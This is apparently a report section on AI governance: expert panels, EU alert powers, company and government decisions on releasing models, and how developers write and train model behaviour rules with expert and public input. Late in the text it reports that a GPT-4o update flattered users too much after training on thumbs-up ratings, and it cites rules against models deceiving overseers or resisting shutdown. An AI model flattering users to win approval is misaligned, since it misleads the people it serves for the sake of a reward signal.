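The report's central problem is partly a question of values. Governments can act on AI risks while the evidence is weak and perhaps regulate needlessly, or they can wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. As in the solvent example, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. A country that hopes AI will make up for its shortage of doctors may fear needless regulation more than a country with plenty of doctors does.

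The UN panel uses the same idea, which it calls an "evidence dilemma", and cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for it. The two bodies share a chair, a central idea and some of their evidence, so a conclusion they both reach about an AI risk has weaker support than one reached by two independent panels.

### The EU panel's power to raise an alert

The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects up to 60 experts for its scientific panel, who serve renewable two-year terms. Most must be nationals of EU or other European Economic Area countries, and the Commission must ensure fair geographic and gender balance. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, members must be independent of every AI provider and may not take instructions from anyone. The four UN panel members who work for large American technology firms would have to leave their jobs to qualify for the EU panel.

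The EU panel can affect access to a model in four steps, which the Act sets out in Articles 90 to 93:

1. The panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model is powerful enough for the Act's strictest rules.
2. It sends a *qualified alert*, with its reasons, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.
3. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model.
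4. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The experts can start this process by issuing an alert, but the Commission decides the outcome. The experts' values affect whether they issue one, because there is no objective threshold for how much risk warrants an alert. In the German survey, AI experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, so a panel of people like them might not issue an alert that most Germans would have wanted. However, the survey's experts weren't members of the EU panel, and the rule on independence may bring in people who worry more.

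Citizens have some control over this process because they elect the European Parliament, which passed the Act with the member governments and could change it. But the alert can only help to keep a model away from Europeans, so the panel can't do anything if a developer decides not to offer them one.

### Who decides who gets a model

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that many decisions about model access "sit inside private firms". Companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. The leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk levels, but they set those levels themselves, and nobody outside has to verify them.

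In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April with the help of advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

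According to Tucker and colleagues, the US Commerce Department soon issued an order under export-control rules that forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. Rudaw, a news outlet in Iraqi Kurdistan, reported that the order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models and that the government lifted it on 30 June. Rudaw also reported that OpenAI had limited one of its models to approved partners at the government's request. Tucker and colleagues complained that officials had imposed and reversed the suspension at their own discretion, with no process set out in law.

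Knowledge that AI produces can raise the same problem as the models. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies had found weaknesses and told the US government. They announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

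### What these decisions take for granted

These companies and officials know far more about the models than the public does. Much of what they had to decide was technical, but cybersecurity experts can't settle all of it.

The panelists had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a model now instead of in two months would bring a 5 percent chance of a serious attack. In a country where the attack would be ten times as bad as the delay, releasing the model now is better if the chance of an attack is below 10 percent (1/10), so people there should want it now. The limit falls to 2 percent (1/50) in a country where the attack would be fifty times as bad, so people there should prefer to wait. The developer usually picks one release date for both countries.

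The UN panel takes a stricter view in its report, calling for rules to ensure that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this would rule out any model with even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever its benefits. Few people apply such a rule to other technologies, and the panel may not have meant it that way. Someone has to decide how small a chance is acceptable, and Anthropic decided this for Mythos.

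Another choice was who should benefit first. Giving Mythos to organisations that maintain widely used software helped many people who never had access to Mythos themselves. A Firefox user in Nairobi gets the same repairs as one in California, but a Kenyan mobile-money company that writes its own code gets much less, because nobody else is looking for flaws in that code. The company might reasonably think that early access should go to those with the weakest defences rather than those with the most users. Anthropic's choice probably protected more people, but that supports the choice only if the number of people protected should determine who gets access first.

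Access decisions also determine which countries wait. According to Rudaw, the Commerce Department's order restricted access by nationality. The December findings reached the US government first, or at least before the public. If the weaknesses affect encryption that people use everywhere, a Brazilian bank has as much at stake as an American one. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is mainly a forecast, so people who accept it could still disagree about whether an American company owes its own government an early warning or owes every government the same one.

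There seems to be no public record of anyone consulting a national public about these decisions. Americans elected the administration that issued the June order, which gives them some indirect control, but people in other countries had none. According to UN figures that the panel cites, 118 countries take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. A UN transcript records Guterres warning at the launch of the panel's report that governments and people will have less say in the outcome if AI advances without shared rules.

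Secrecy and urgency explain some of this. A company can't poll the public about a flaw in Linux before it is fixed, and an attack could come before a deliberative poll is finished. But the general question of who should get access, and when, comes up repeatedly, and asking it reveals nothing to attackers. Pollsters could describe a model that finds hidden flaws in software and ask whether its developer should release it to everyone at once, give it first to the organisations with the most users, or reserve some early places for poorer countries. People in Nigeria, India and Brazil have already considered more complicated questions in the Meta and Stanford forums.

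## Who decides how AI models behave

Companies also decide what their models say and do. When someone asks a chatbot about suicide, an election or God, the answer reflects value judgements that other people made beforehand. Developers write some of these judgements down as *model behaviour rules*. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct.

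The developers' documents show whom they consulted about these rules and, less often, what those people thought. This evidence concerns actual advisers and survey participants, but most of it comes from companies describing their own work.

### From a written rule to a model's answer

A written rule changes a model's behaviour only after the developer has turned it into training material. Methods vary, but the usual steps are:

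1. Staff write the rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft reflected the company's existing documentation, its research and its experience in designing model behaviour.
2. People or AI models write answers that follow the rules, or compare several answers to the same question and pick the best.
3. The developer trains the model to imitate the good answers. It often also trains a second model to predict which answers the raters would prefer, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well.
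4. Staff and outsiders test the model with difficult questions. Bad answers lead to new examples or new rules.

Experts mostly advise on the rules or help with the tests. The public can respond to surveys and consultations about the rules, or rate a chatbot's answers while using it. Many of the comparisons between answers come from paid raters or AI models.

Raters' values can influence how a model behaves even after the rules are finished, because raters have to interpret the rules. If a rule requires "balanced" answers about assisted dying, a rater who considers assisted dying murder and one who considers it a right will probably disagree about which answers are balanced. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a real example, a rule that models should generally help with requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI notes that this could be interpreted in many ways.

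Examples in a model spec help only if they cover the hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases. In those cases, raters' own opinions or patterns in the training text may shape the model's answers instead.

Training can also exaggerate a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A, which calls assisted dying acceptable, and 40 percent prefer answer B, which calls it wrong. In a common method, the scoring model learns scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ for the two answers such that

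share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)).

If 60 percent of raters prefer A to B, the scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)/*λ*), where *λ* is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. If the odds were equal at first and *λ* is 0.1, they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The fully trained model would choose A over B 98 percent of the time, although 40 percent of the raters preferred B.

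A higher *λ* would weaken this effect. At *λ* = 1 the model would give A 60 percent of the time, but the answer each user got would depend on chance. Developers could instead ask raters to compare answers that explain both views.

### Experts who advise developers

OpenAI's most international group of experts worked on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. According to the research survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 conversations, and an AI model grades the answers using criteria that physicians wrote.

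Each HealthBench criterion adds or subtracts points, and choosing how many involves a value judgement. A physician who awards eight points for sending a patient to hospital and subtracts two for alarming her needlessly has judged a missed emergency worse than an unnecessary trip. The Canadian doctors in the warfarin study weighed strokes against bleeds differently from how patients did. If HealthBench's physicians differ from patients in a similar way, a model could score well by giving advice that suits doctors better than the people who ask for it.

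The physicians could influence what counted as a good answer, and so which weaknesses the test revealed. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' worst-case performance was a third lower than their average, and that they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. But companies don't have to change or withhold a model because of its test score. The test also involved only four or five physicians per country on average, too few to represent a country's doctors, let alone its patients.

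OpenAI's council on well-being is much smaller and less international. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reports that the council has eight members, with expertise in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. All the institutions it names are American except the University of Oxford. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company had already been consulting many of the members informally, for instance about parental controls. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reports that one member, Robert K. Ross, had previously advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit.

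The council advises OpenAI and helps define "healthy interactions with AI" for all ages. Clinical research can show whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers more anxious. It's less helpful for deciding whether a teenager should be able to confide in a chatbot without her parents knowing, since a psychologist in Boston and a father in Manila could agree about the effects and still disagree about what should be allowed. The council can raise that question with OpenAI but can't decide it.

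Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company said it had asked outside experts for feedback while writing the document, and would probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields about later versions. Including theologians could bring in religious views that are scarce among AI researchers, as the reserved seats on France's ethics committee do. But Anthropic described these experts by field, not country, and its own staff decided what to do with their comments.

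Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for AI models on 14 September 2026 and opened a six-week public consultation. It planned to revise the draft and use it to guide model development from 2027. Anyone could comment, including experts, but the draft was 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). People who read and respond to a document of that length are unlikely to be typical of any national public.

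Outside researchers also help Microsoft with testing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an alliance with 18 universities on six continents for *red teaming*, or trying to make a model misbehave. A team in Nairobi might find that a safeguard works in English but fails in Swahili. The team would be providing local knowledge, as national experts can, and wouldn't need to share Kenyans' values to do so.

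None of these groups is a national expert panel in the full sense, because the developers don't describe any country as having a right to a seat. The experts also don't vote on the rules, so a company's employees make the final value judgements. How far those employees differ from the public may matter more than how far the advisers do. In Pew's American survey, AI experts at companies were much less likely than the public to distrust AI companies.

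### Members of the public as authors of a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI* to test what would happen if the public wrote a chatbot's rules. About 1,000 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, sex, income and region, voted on proposed rules and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

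The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements. The voting software had found two groups of participants with different opinions, and the researchers kept the statements that had enough support in both. They then rewrote these as instructions that an AI model could use to compare answers.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making answers accessible, for instance to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe the behaviour people wanted, while Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

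When the researchers trained one model on each constitution, the differences were much smaller. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. They also showed similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's rules had lower bias scores in nine categories, including age, disability and religion.

A large difference between two written constitutions led to only small differences in the models' measured behaviour. Perhaps most chatbot questions have answers that either document would support. But the tests covered few of the questions on which Americans disagree, and the selection method had already removed many rules that would have mattered for them. If one group wanted a model to defend abortion rights and the other wanted it to oppose abortion, the method would have excluded both rules. All the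 participants were American, so the experiment also couldn't show how much a constitution from another country would differ.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In 2025, OpenAI followed these with a more international survey of about 1,000 people, who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

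Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 questions and explained their rankings. The questions were ones on which people might reasonably want different answers. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

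How high 80 percent agreement is depends on how OpenAI measured it. Four answers make six pairs. If agreement means putting a pair in the same order, a random ranking would score 50 percent, and a typical participant would have disagreed with the model on about one pair of the six. It would also help to know how often two participants agreed with each other. If that was also 80 percent, the Spec predicted a person's preferences as well as another participant's answers did. The AI model had also learned from data on human preferences during earlier training, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

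The survey is even less informative about individual countries. If a third of the 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 37 each on average, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The survey could have missed a noticeable difference between countries, such as Kenyans disagreeing with the Spec more than Japanese participants did.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. An AI system proposed some changes, and a researcher who had read the participants' explanations proposed others. In one conversation, the researcher recognized that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the AI system did not.

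OpenAI's reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Some changes only clarified the wording of an existing principle, while others altered the principle itself. OpenAI was less willing to change rules ranked higher in its instruction hierarchy. The proposals it didn't adopt mainly concerned erotica and political messages tailored to particular people.

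OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution about both personalized political messages and erotica. Someone who judges a single political message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them, each written for its recipient. Participants also rated erotica without being asked to consider children's safety. A deliberative poll could have explained those risks to participants before they answered. OpenAI didn't do this, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they wanted.

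No successor to this survey seems to have appeared in 2026, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in. Stanford's separate forums with AI companies continued. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

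Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, the company sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users give instructions within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This gives users some control over their own conversations, but the public as a whole has no formal say in where the boundaries are.

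### Assisted dying in Denmark and France

Suppose a woman in Denmark and a man in France each ask a chatbot whether it would be wrong to help a dying parent who wants to end her life. The model should give each of them correct information about their own country's law and about care for the dying. It should also respond kindly and watch for signs that the user is the one who wants to die. None of this settles the moral question, and a developer could take a rule for answering it from several sources.

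| Source of the rule | Answer in Denmark | Answer in France |
|---|---|---|
| One global panel of experts | Explain both sides without taking one | Explain both sides without taking one |
| Each country's experts | Lean against assisted dying | Accept it under strict conditions |
| Each country's public opinion | Lean towards accepting it | Lean towards accepting it |

The expert answers in the middle row come from the Danish council's 2023 opinion and the French committee's 2022 opinion. The bottom row reflects polls in both countries. The global panel's rule is invented, but plausible for experts who can't agree on a verdict.

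A model that followed national experts would answer differently in the two countries, even though the two publics lean the same way. Dividing the work by country brings a model closer to a national public only if the national experts share that public's views, and on this question the Danish council doesn't seem to. The council was also judging a law, so a rule that turned its conclusion into advice for a grieving daughter would apply it to something the members hadn't considered. A French model that followed its national committee would have reversed its advice between 2013 and 2022, although public opinion didn't reverse in a similar way.

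A global rule would treat the two users alike, but the people writing it would still have to decide which arguments to include, how long to spend on each and which to put first. If experts everywhere differed from their publics in the same way, even an answer meant to be neutral would be tilted. Most of the international bioethics scholars, for example, accepted voluntary euthanasia. A panel of people like them might treat the permissive view as the ordinary one and the opposing view as a religious exception, which would suit some countries much better than others.

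A rule based on public opinion would depend on how pollsters worded the question. The standard French question described unbearable and incurable illness, so its result wouldn't be evidence of public support for a model's answer about a tired but healthy 85-year-old.

Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 Model Spec has a new default on following relevant social norms, and that "care" includes following professional norms. On assisted dying in Denmark, the public's norm and the experts' norm may conflict, so somebody still has to decide which is relevant.

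National rules also require the developer to guess which country a user belongs to. An Algerian student in Lyon, for example, would get the French answer. Panel selectors face the same uncertainty when an expert works outside their country of citizenship, but they can ask the expert.

### Minorities under a national majority's rule

National rules are attractive because they can reduce the number of people a model contradicts. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 80 percent of people accept assisted dying in one and 30 percent in the other. If a model told everyone that assisted dying was acceptable, it would contradict 20 percent of people in the first country and 70 percent in the second, or 45 percent overall. If it followed each country's majority, it would contradict 20 percent in the first and 30 percent in the second, or 25 percent overall.

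But this calculation counts everyone who disagrees equally, and some people have much more at stake. In the permissive country, the 20 percent may include disabled people who already feel like a burden. A chatbot that calls assisted dying a reasonable choice could add to the pressure that worried the Danish council. In the restrictive country, a dying patient might ask where assistance is legal and get a lecture instead.

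The harm can be worse when the disagreement is about who someone is. In a country where most people condemn homosexuality, a gay teenager might ask a chatbot about it because it isn't safe to ask anyone he knows. If the model followed the majority, he would read that he is immoral. Someone who has left the majority's religion could be in the same position. Training can make this worse if it turns a preference held by 60 percent of people into an answer that nearly everyone gets.

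A global rule can protect users in a minority, but the majority may see it as a foreign company imposing its morality. Parents in a religious country can fairly complain if a chatbot treats their beliefs as a prejudice to correct, and a rule written by experts in California isn't neutral just because it applies everywhere. A chatbot could describe the majority's view accurately and respectfully without endorsing it or condemning the person who asked.

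Another option is to let users choose. OpenAI suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting different perspectives and values. A gay teenager and a religious parent could then have different settings. However, many people never change a default, and the teenager may not control his own account. Matching a model to each user's morality could also confirm whatever that user already believes.

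### Which rules should follow opinion

Some rules should stay the same whatever a national majority wants. Microsoft's draft code contains red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying its models can override. As Gibson reports, the models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people to evade human oversight, or resist shutdown by authorised people. If most people in one country wanted a chatbot to help attack a neighbour's power grid, a national poll would leave out the people who would lose their electricity. Basic rights within a country should also not depend on majority opinion, since they exist partly to protect people from majorities.

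Even here, the public may have a claim to influence exactly where the limits are. The draft code prohibits exploit code, which takes advantage of flaws in software. A hospital's security team might need such code to test its own systems, so a strict rule reduces one risk and increases another. As with the solvent, experts can estimate both risks, but they have no special authority over how much protection the hospital should give up to make attacks harder elsewhere.

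The case for public input is stronger for tone and ordinary defaults. Expertise can't settle whether a chatbot should be formal or joke with its users, or how readily it should write a violent scene for a novel. If most Japanese users want more formality than most Brazilians do, a developer can accommodate both with little downside for anyone else.

But people's immediate reactions can be a poor guide, even on tone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People may like flattery in a single conversation and still not want a model that flatters everyone, so a survey asking whether models should flatter users could give a different result from ratings of individual answers.

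Contested moral questions such as assisted dying are harder to assign to either experts or the public. Experts can correct false claims about the law or about what happens in countries that allow it. But the Danish and French bodies disagreed about whether to allow it, so a developer can't simply defer to experts. It shouldn't adopt a poll result as the answer either, because of how that would affect the minority. The public's strongest claim is to decide how the model handles the disagreement: whether it should offer an opinion at all, which views it must present fairly, and when it should encourage someone to talk to a doctor or a priest.

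A developer could put those questions to random samples of people in Denmark and France, include people who are dying or disabled, and publish the results alongside the rule it adopts. NICE's Citizens Council worked somewhat like this, and NICE explained why it rejected the council's advice on the rule of rescue. OpenAI's account of its survey does some of this, since it names topics on which participants disagreed with the Spec and gives some reasons for not adopting their views.
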